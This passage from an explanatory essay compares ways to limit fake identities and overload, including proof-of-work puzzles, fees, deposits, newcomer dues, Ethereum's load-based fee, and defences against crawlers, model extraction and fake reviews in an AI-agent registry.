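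| Requirement | One honest customer loses | 24,000 identities lose |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle that takes one cent of computing | 1 cent | $240 |
| Fee of $5 | $5 | $120,000 |
| Deposit of $50, returned after a week | 5 cents of interest | $1,150 of interest, or about $121,000 if one in ten forfeits its deposit |
| A tenth of the usual allowance for 30 days | 27 days' worth of allowance | the same for each identity, but all of them can wait at once |

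### Puzzles against junk mail

The idea of requiring people to do computation comes from email. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that senders compute a "pricing function" for each message. The function must take moderate effort to compute, doing many at once must not reduce the effort for each, and the answer must be easy to check. One example is finding a square root modulo a large prime. For a 1,024-bit prime, finding the root takes about 1,000 multiplications, while checking it takes one.

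The calculation depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a spammer can't reuse an answer. Recipients could exempt their friends, and a central authority would hold a secret shortcut for approved bulk mail, such as conference announcements.

Hashcash, which Adam Back proposed independently in 1997, uses a puzzle much like the one in Douceur's paper. Finding text whose hash begins with twenty zero bits takes about a million attempts on average. Back (2002) explains in *Hashcash* that a server can also send visitors fresh challenges and make them harder when it is busy, so that it serves people roughly in proportion to their computing power. Nobody has a reason to use extra names if every request requires a puzzle, whereas a puzzle at registration only makes each name harder to get.

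In 2004 Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard an email puzzle would have to be to deter spam. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day and that the spammer would want to make another $1 in profit. At 0.1 cents per email, a price spammers had charged in the past, the computer would have to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in that $2. Each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to limit the computer to that number.

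The average computer sent only about 60 ordinary emails a day, which seems well under the limit the puzzles would set. But an old computer might take four times as long to solve each puzzle as a spammer's new one, which would limit its owner to 500 emails a day.

Spammers also hijack other people's computers. Reducing spam from a million such machines to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would require a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes per message. Laurie and Clayton compared the resulting limits on sending with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The daily limits would have blocked some email from 0.62% or 1.56% of customers, depending on the calculation. Hourly limits would have affected 5% or 13%, because many people switch on their computers just before sending a batch of messages.

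Most replies kept the puzzle but exempted some senders. Adam Back pointed to a system that required a puzzle only for a first message between strangers. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the calculation but would add many complications. Back's own software did not require Hashcash and used it only to keep filters from mistaking honest mail for spam. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, suggested requiring a puzzle only for mail that looks like spam. According to CircleID, Camp and Liu proposed combining puzzles with senders' reputations. These schemes may well work better than a puzzle for everyone, but the recipient first needs some other way to tell which senders are probably honest.

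The same problem arises when registration requires solving a puzzle. If a computer costs $1 a day, one cent buys 14 minutes of its time. A puzzle that cost as much as an average American phone verification, 26 cents, would occupy a newcomer's computer for more than six hours. Even if a day of computing cost $5, the puzzle would take 75 minutes.

### Puzzles against AI crawlers

Some websites now use puzzles against AI crawlers, programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Anubis, for example, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle similar to Hashcash before the page loads.

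Caps on each internet address often fail against crawlers. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes how AI bots and crawlers slowed the Community Science Institute's website, which publishes data on local water quality, for human visitors. They made up an estimated 80–95% of the site's traffic over 20 days. The bots used many addresses and stayed within the limit on each one.

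A puzzle for each address would add very little to a crawler's costs. A crawler that solved a one-second puzzle for each of 10,000 addresses would need less than three hours of computing, which would cost 12 cents if computing costs $1 a day. A one-second puzzle for every page would cost it about $12 per million pages. Puzzles may still stop crawlers that cannot run the puzzle's code, but their operators can add that ability. A fall in traffic during the first week would therefore be weak evidence that a puzzle works in the long run.

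### Harder puzzles for suspicious queries

Puzzles burden honest users less if suspicious users get harder ones. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, tested this as a defence against people who copy an image classifier by collecting its answers.

The system estimates how much each answer reveals by having up to 250 separate models vote on the same picture. The more the models disagree, the more the answer reveals. The service adds up these estimates for each user and compares the total with what an honest user would reach after the same number of queries. The required computing time grows exponentially with the difference.

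The table gives results for a classifier of handwritten digits. Accuracy refers to the model that each user trained on the answers.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 10,000 | 73.6 seconds | 83.9 seconds | 98.4% |
| Copier with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 73.6 seconds | 21,283 seconds | 98.7% |
| Copier with pictures of digits | 8,000 | 58.9 seconds | 67.1 seconds | 99.5% |

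The copier with unrelated photographs needed 289 times as long, almost six hours. The copier with suitable pictures made the most accurate copy and took only 14% longer, the same increase as the honest user. In a test with small color photographs, the time rose by 23% for the honest user and 24% for the copier with suitable pictures.

Waiting out the longest delay in the table, six hours, is also cheap. It costs about $2.50 on a computer that costs $10 a day, so this defence would mainly slow a copier down.

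Copiers could reduce even that delay by using several accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that copiers would still have to solve puzzles on every account, but each new account starts with a clean record. Suppose the puzzle time doubles for every 100 units of excess information. One account with an excess of 1,000 units gets puzzles that take 1,024 times as long as normal, while ten accounts with an excess of 100 units each get puzzles that take only twice as long. As in quadratic voting, splitting activity across accounts avoids the steep increase.

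Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that the service could instead price each query by what it reveals, regardless of which account sends it. Using extra accounts would then save nothing, but the researchers did not test this version. This pricing would also do little against a lab that forwards its own customers' ordinary questions, as Anthropic says Moonshot did.

### An entry price that rises during an attack

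Another approach is to charge more when an unusual number of identities join. Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, call this kind of defence resource burning, because participants must verifiably use up something such as computing power. Their system, Ergo, works like this:

1. The server estimates how often honest participants normally join.
2. Each newcomer solves a puzzle whose difficulty is 1 plus the number of identities that have recently joined. "Recently" means within the time it normally takes for one honest participant to join.
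3. Once enough identities have joined or left, the server gives every member an easy puzzle at the same moment and removes those who don't solve it in time.

The third step is Douceur's simultaneous test, so an attacker's computing power limits how many identities it can keep.

Suppose one honest participant normally joins each minute, and an attacker adds 100 fakes in a minute. The attacker must do 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units of work, and an honest newcomer who arrives just after the fakes must do 101. With 1,000 fakes, the attacker must do 500,500 units and the newcomer 1,001. Adding ten times as many fakes therefore takes the attacker about a hundred times as much work and the newcomer about ten times as much.

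More generally, if the attacker spends at rate T and honest participants join at rate J, honest participants together spend at a rate of the order of

√(T × J) + J

Honest participants' costs therefore grow only with the square root of the attacker's. An earlier system had a similar bound under stricter assumptions, and *ToGCom* (2020) cites a proof that this bound is the best possible, up to constant factors. In simulations based on four networks, Ergo cut honest participants' costs by up to a factor of 100 compared with older defences. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for a server that charges for each job instead of for entry, provided the server can estimate honest demand well.

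Ergo guarantees that fakes stay below a sixth of all identities if the attacker has no more than an eighteenth of the system's computing power. That may be enough to protect a vote, but it is a poor way to enforce a cap, because a service with 150,000 identities could have 24,000 fakes and still be within the guarantee.

A sudden rush of honest customers also looks like an attack. If 1,000 fans registered for a concert sale in a minute when the expected number was one, the last fan's puzzle would be 1,000 times as hard as the first fan's.

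### Fees and deposits

A fee is simpler than a puzzle, and the money goes to somebody instead of being spent on computation, but people differ in how easily they can pay. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that an entry fee can exclude poorer people and still be too low to deter the wealthiest from misbehaving. A professional reseller cares mostly about profit, and a $5 fee is trivial beside the $400 each account earns in the toy shop.

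A refundable deposit costs honest customers much less than a fee. At 5% interest, leaving $50 with a service for a week costs about 5 cents. It costs an evader the same if the service never catches anyone, so the deposit deters evaders only if they risk losing it. If the service catches one false identity in ten, the evader loses an average of $5 per identity, about as much as under a $5 fee, while most honest customers lose only 5 cents.

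But some honest customers will lose their deposits too. If the service wrongly flags 1% of them, each of those customers loses $50, and the average loss across all honest customers is 50 cents, ten times the interest. A service that keeps forfeited deposits also has a reason to flag too many people. Friedman and Resnick note that a forfeitable bond needs a central authority to judge behavior, while a fee does not.

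The deposit may also have to be very large. When the toy shop caught one false account in five, the loss per caught account had to exceed $1,950. Canceling the order makes up $400 of that loss, so the deposit would have to exceed $1,550, and few people would leave that much to buy four toys.

The service also has to catch an evader before it returns the deposit after a week, because the evader can then use the same $50 for another identity. Holding deposits for longer gives the service more time to investigate, but makes it harder for people with little money to take part. An operation with 24,000 identities would need $1.2 million at once, which might stop a small group but probably not a large AI lab.

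### An agent registry with almost free reviews

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering and rating AI agents on a blockchain, shows what can happen when identities and reputations cost very little. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines its records on three blockchains up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
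|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Median cost of posting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were placeholders, which are not necessarily fraudulent. One platform registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, agents are spread evenly across wallets, but this does not prove that they have many independent owners.

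The registry's only rule against self-promotion bars an agent's owner or authorized operator from reviewing the agent, but either can evade it by using a new wallet. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of reviews came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose first funds could be traced to the same source. As with airdrops, a shared source suggests a link but doesn't prove one.

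On all three blockchains, one perfect review was enough to raise the median agent's average score above 90 out of 100. On Base this cost about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments. A manipulator would therefore gain little from many agents, but the manipulation costs even less. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

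Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring reviewers to post a stake that they lose if someone successfully disputes the review. They also want to limit influence per principal rather than per address, which brings back the problem of identifying principals. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits how much money an agent's reputation can put at risk, using limits on trust between agents much like those Cheng and Friedman studied.

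### Newcomers' dues

Reputations are also much less effective if people can abandon bad ones. Friedman and Resnick studied this in a game where people meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheater who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing.

If names are permanent, players can punish a cheat the next time they meet, and nearly everyone cooperates. But a cheat who can freely take a new name can come back as a newcomer. One solution is for established players to cheat newcomers some of the time, while newcomers cooperate anyway to become established. Anyone who changes names has to go through this again.

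When an established player cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 1 instead of earning 1, and the established player earns 2 instead of 1, so their combined payoff falls by 1. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium produces much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers. Distrusting newcomers only after someone has cheated would make little difference, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

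If a share α of players leaves each round and new ones replace them, dues reduce the average payoff from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

When 10% of participants leave each round, the loss is about 5%. Newcomers pay dues first and later recover part of them by collecting dues from others, so those who leave early do worst.

Friedman and Resnick preferred instead to give each person one irreplaceable pseudonym per community, much like a personhood credential. Newcomers would then not need to prove themselves.

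A small starting allowance is a milder form of dues. Suppose a service allows 10 requests a day for the first 30 days and 100 a day afterwards. An honest newcomer gives up 2,700 requests, which is wasteful unless other customers need the capacity. Someone who wants 24,000 accounts can open them all on the same day and, after 30 days, make 2.4 million requests a day. Requiring a purchase from each account would make the total bill grow with the number of accounts, while a waiting period mostly penalizes people who could not plan ahead.

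## Limiting total load instead of identities

A service that only needs to avoid overload can cap total activity without identifying the principals behind it. In the earlier damping example, the system could safely absorb 100,000 actions a day, but a limit of 100 per agent allowed 595,000 because 50 of the 1,000 principals ran 100 agents each. If the system instead stops accepting actions once the day's total reaches 100,000, extra agents cannot raise the total past that limit.

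The total limit doesn't determine how those actions are divided among users, though. If all 5,950 agents submit requests at the same rate, the 50 heavy users take 84% of the total, and everyone else gets about 17 actions each instead of 100. Users who run more agents still get more actions, but they now take them from other users instead of adding load to the system.

### Sharing an internet link

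Internet engineers have argued about the same problem for decades. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, gives each connection on a crowded link a roughly equal share of the capacity. If Ann and Ben have one connection each, they each get about half the link. If Ann opens eight more, she has nine of the ten connections and gets about 90% of the link.

In *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), Bob Briscoe of the telecom company BT argued that fairness between connections is meaningless because one user can open many of them. He compared it to calling food rations fair because the boxes are all the same size, however many boxes each person gets. File-sharing programs already exploited this by opening more connections and keeping them open longer. Counting each pair of sender and receiver as one connection would not solve the problem, because users can relay one another's traffic. Three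 pairs of users who do this can make three transfers look like nine.

Briscoe wanted to hold users accountable for the congestion they cause, which he measured as the data they send multiplied by the fraction that the link cannot carry. Data sent when the link has spare capacity therefore doesn't count. In his example, two users send 200 and 300 kilobits a second into a link that can carry 450. The link cannot carry 50 of the 500 kilobits it receives each second, or 10%, so in half a second the users cause 10 and 15 kilobits of congestion. If the second user splits the traffic among three connections, each causes 5 kilobits and the total is still 15.

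An internet provider could give each customer a monthly congestion allowance. The provider would still need to identify customers, but only where they connect, and it already knows whom it bills there. A router in the middle of the network can't tell which connections belong to the same customer. Someone who wanted a second allowance would have to pay for a second subscription.

In *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, Floyd and Allman (2008) defended rough equality between connections. This approach needs little from the network because users' own computers do the work, and Floyd and Allman knew of no frequent collapses or intolerable unfairness. They conceded that users could exploit the system, but denied that "you get what you pay for" was a widely shared goal. They also warned that if nothing protected ordinary traffic, richer users could leave poorer ones with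 too little capacity on a crowded link. In the mailing-list post *why fair sharing?*, Antonov (2007) objected that providers maximize profit, so they would rather favor their most profitable customers than allocate by cost.

Briscoe's view did not prevail, and in 2023 Zapletal and Kuipers's *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness* still called equal rates the conventional definition of fairness. But Floyd and Allman's evidence comes from a network where most software followed the same rules for slowing down, and some of it limited its own connections. Windows XP Home, for example, allowed five file-sharing connections at a time. Someone who writes their own agents can leave such limits out.

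### A price that responds to load

Ethereum charges for load directly. Its unit of work is gas, and a simple transfer of money uses 21,000 units. Since August 2021, every transaction has had to pay a base fee per unit of gas under a rule called EIP-1559, which Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *Fee market change for ETH 1.0 chain*, first proposed. Ethereum processes transactions in batches called blocks, and the fee changes after each block:

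new fee = old fee × (1 + 1/8 × (gas used − target) / target)

If the target is 30 million gas and a block uses 45 million, the fee rises by 6.25%. A block can use at most twice the target, so the fee never rises or falls by more than 12.5% per block. Users who want priority can add a tip.

Splitting a load among wallets does not lower the fee. If the base fee is b and n wallets use g₁, g₂, …, gₙ units of gas, they pay

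b × g₁ + b × g₂ + … + b × gₙ = b × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

which is what one wallet would pay for the same work. With the example prices in Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, a transfer costs $1.26. A hundred transfers cost $126 whether they come from one wallet or a hundred. If the sender first has to put money into a hundred new wallets, that takes another hundred transfers and doubles the bill.

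However, this only works because everyone pays the same rate. If Ethereum charged heavy users more per unit to protect small ones, heavy users would again benefit from splitting their activity across accounts, as voters do in quadratic voting.

### Floods, rushes and oscillation

A flood that keeps every block full quickly becomes expensive. Roughgarden considered a group of miners, who produced Ethereum's blocks at the time, filling every block with their own transactions. The table extends his calculation, which assumes four blocks a minute, a price of $600 per ether (Ethereum's currency), and a very low starting fee, at which a simple transfer costs just over one cent.

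| Length of flood | Attackers have spent | A simple transfer now costs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $1,100 | 13 cents |
| 10 minutes | $13,000 | $1.40 |
| 15 minutes | $141,000 | $15 |
| 30 minutes | $165 million | $17,000 |

The attackers can't reduce this cost by using more wallets, but everyone else faces the same fee. The flood would price out most people sending small sums long before it became unaffordable for a rich attacker. After the flood ended, the fee would take about 26 minutes of empty blocks to return to its starting level.

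The fee takes more than a minute to double, so a rush of agents might be over before the fee could restrain it. Until the fee rises enough, the main protection is the hard limit on each block. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (2021) examined Ethereum's first month under the new rule and found that the fee adjusted slowly during bursts of demand and that block sizes swung chaotically, although the rule met its goals on average.

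Roughgarden describes how a price can cause such swings. In his example, the fee rises by half after a full block and falls by a third after an empty one. Many users are waiting, willing to pay between 10% and 40% more than the current fee. They fill the next block, and the fee rises by half. Nobody will pay that much, so the following block is empty, the fee falls back, and the cycle repeats. With Ethereum's smaller steps, this oscillation would eventually stop, though possibly only after many blocks.

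He thought such cycles unlikely in practice because users choose their price limits in different ways, and suggested that software could add some randomness if necessary. Agents that run on the same model might choose very similar limits, so a market that used this kind of price to reduce their activity could need that randomness.

It is less clear how much a higher price reduces use. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (Anchuri and Mamageishvili, 2026) estimates that, for wallets with at least 500 transactions, a 10% higher fee reduces gas use by only 0.06% on Ethereum and 0.36% on Arbitrum. These estimates hold the number of transactions constant, so they exclude the effect of people sending fewer transactions, which probably matters more for damping.

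### Bots that fill spare capacity

When capacity is plentiful, a load-based price can fall close to zero, making activity of very little value worthwhile. This happened on Base, a cheaper network built on Ethereum, after it began expanding its capacity in March 2024. Bots sent huge numbers of speculative transactions, most of which checked several exchanges for a price difference and traded only if they found one. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bots' gas use grew 184-fold by June 2025, while other gas use grew about 11-fold.

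A tighter limit on the total also affected honest users. In June 2025 Base cut its gas target from 70 million to 50 million. Over the next 30 days, the bots used 34% less gas than in the previous 30, but everyone else used 24% less.

Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and had raised it tenfold by early February, according to its *Configuration Changelog*. The minimum makes every speculative attempt cost something, even when there is spare capacity. The bots' average daily gas use was 28% lower in February than in October, though Wang and colleagues note that other factors may have contributed. A minimum fee works without identifying the bots because it applies to each attempt, but it also raises the price for honest users who would have paid less.

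Neither the limit nor the fee prevents one party from taking most of the capacity. Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* found that two operators produced more than 80% of the speculative bot traffic on Base. They rotated the programs they used, so the traffic seemed to come from many sources until Flashbots traced the profits to shared addresses. Flashbots has an interest in the subject because it promotes its own auction as the remedy.

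The bots used about 56% of Base's gas in February 2025 but paid 14% of its fees. Wang and colleagues attribute a similar gap to the bots' low tips. Ordinary users who paid more for priority therefore contributed a disproportionate share of the network's revenue.

### Small votes for newcomers

Selling votes at a uniform price would prevent splitting from paying, but it would give the most influence to the richest voters. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, instead limits how much influence each new identity has. The proposal is a set of rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base by reviewing and voting on entries. Every new agent starts with a minimum voting weight, w_min, and gains more as its contributions pass review. Someone who adds m new identities therefore gains influence at most in proportion to

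m × w_min

If a newcomer's vote counts for 0.01 and a trusted agent's counts for 1, then 50 new identities add half a trusted vote, but 10,000 add as much as 100 trusted agents. Johnson warns that agents cost almost nothing to create, so an attacker with enough of them could outweigh the established members. Johnson therefore also recommends limiting how fast people can create identities, charging operators to register and looking for suspicious behavior.

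The bound also applies only while the identities are new. They have to earn greater weight through useful contributions, but capable agents may be able to produce those with little effort. Johnson also caps the weight of each established agent, but acknowledges that one party can evade this cap by spreading its influence over several agents. The accompanying simulation uses a fixed population of 100 agents, so it doesn't test what happens when someone keeps adding agents.

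A stricter rule would limit the combined weight of all newcomers, perhaps to 10% of each vote. Fake newcomers could then never exceed that share, however many there were. But if 950 of 1,000 newcomers were fake, the 50 honest ones would together have 0.5% of the vote.

### Which harms depend on identity

To decide whether a cap needs identities, a designer can ask whether the same activity would do as much harm if it came from many independent people. Too many requests will crash a server no matter who sends them, so a total limit or a load-based price can protect it. The cascade in which shopping agents all rush from one seller to the next also does harm no matter who runs the agents. A market-wide pause stops all of them, including those of someone who runs a thousand.

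Identity matters when the harm is that one party has too much. The toy shop's fixed stock doesn't stop a reseller from buying all of it. A vote is unfair if one person casts a hundred ballots, even if the total number of ballots is normal. The Hunts' soybean holdings broke the limit only because the family was acting together.

Preventing distillation also depends on identity, even though distillation takes a great many requests. A large AI lab can afford to pay for them, and a limit on Claude's total use would mostly hurt Anthropic's other customers.

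Many operators want to prevent overload and also share their service's capacity fairly. They can set per-identity limits within a limit on total load. A mistake about identity may then reduce honest users' share, but it does not bring down the service.
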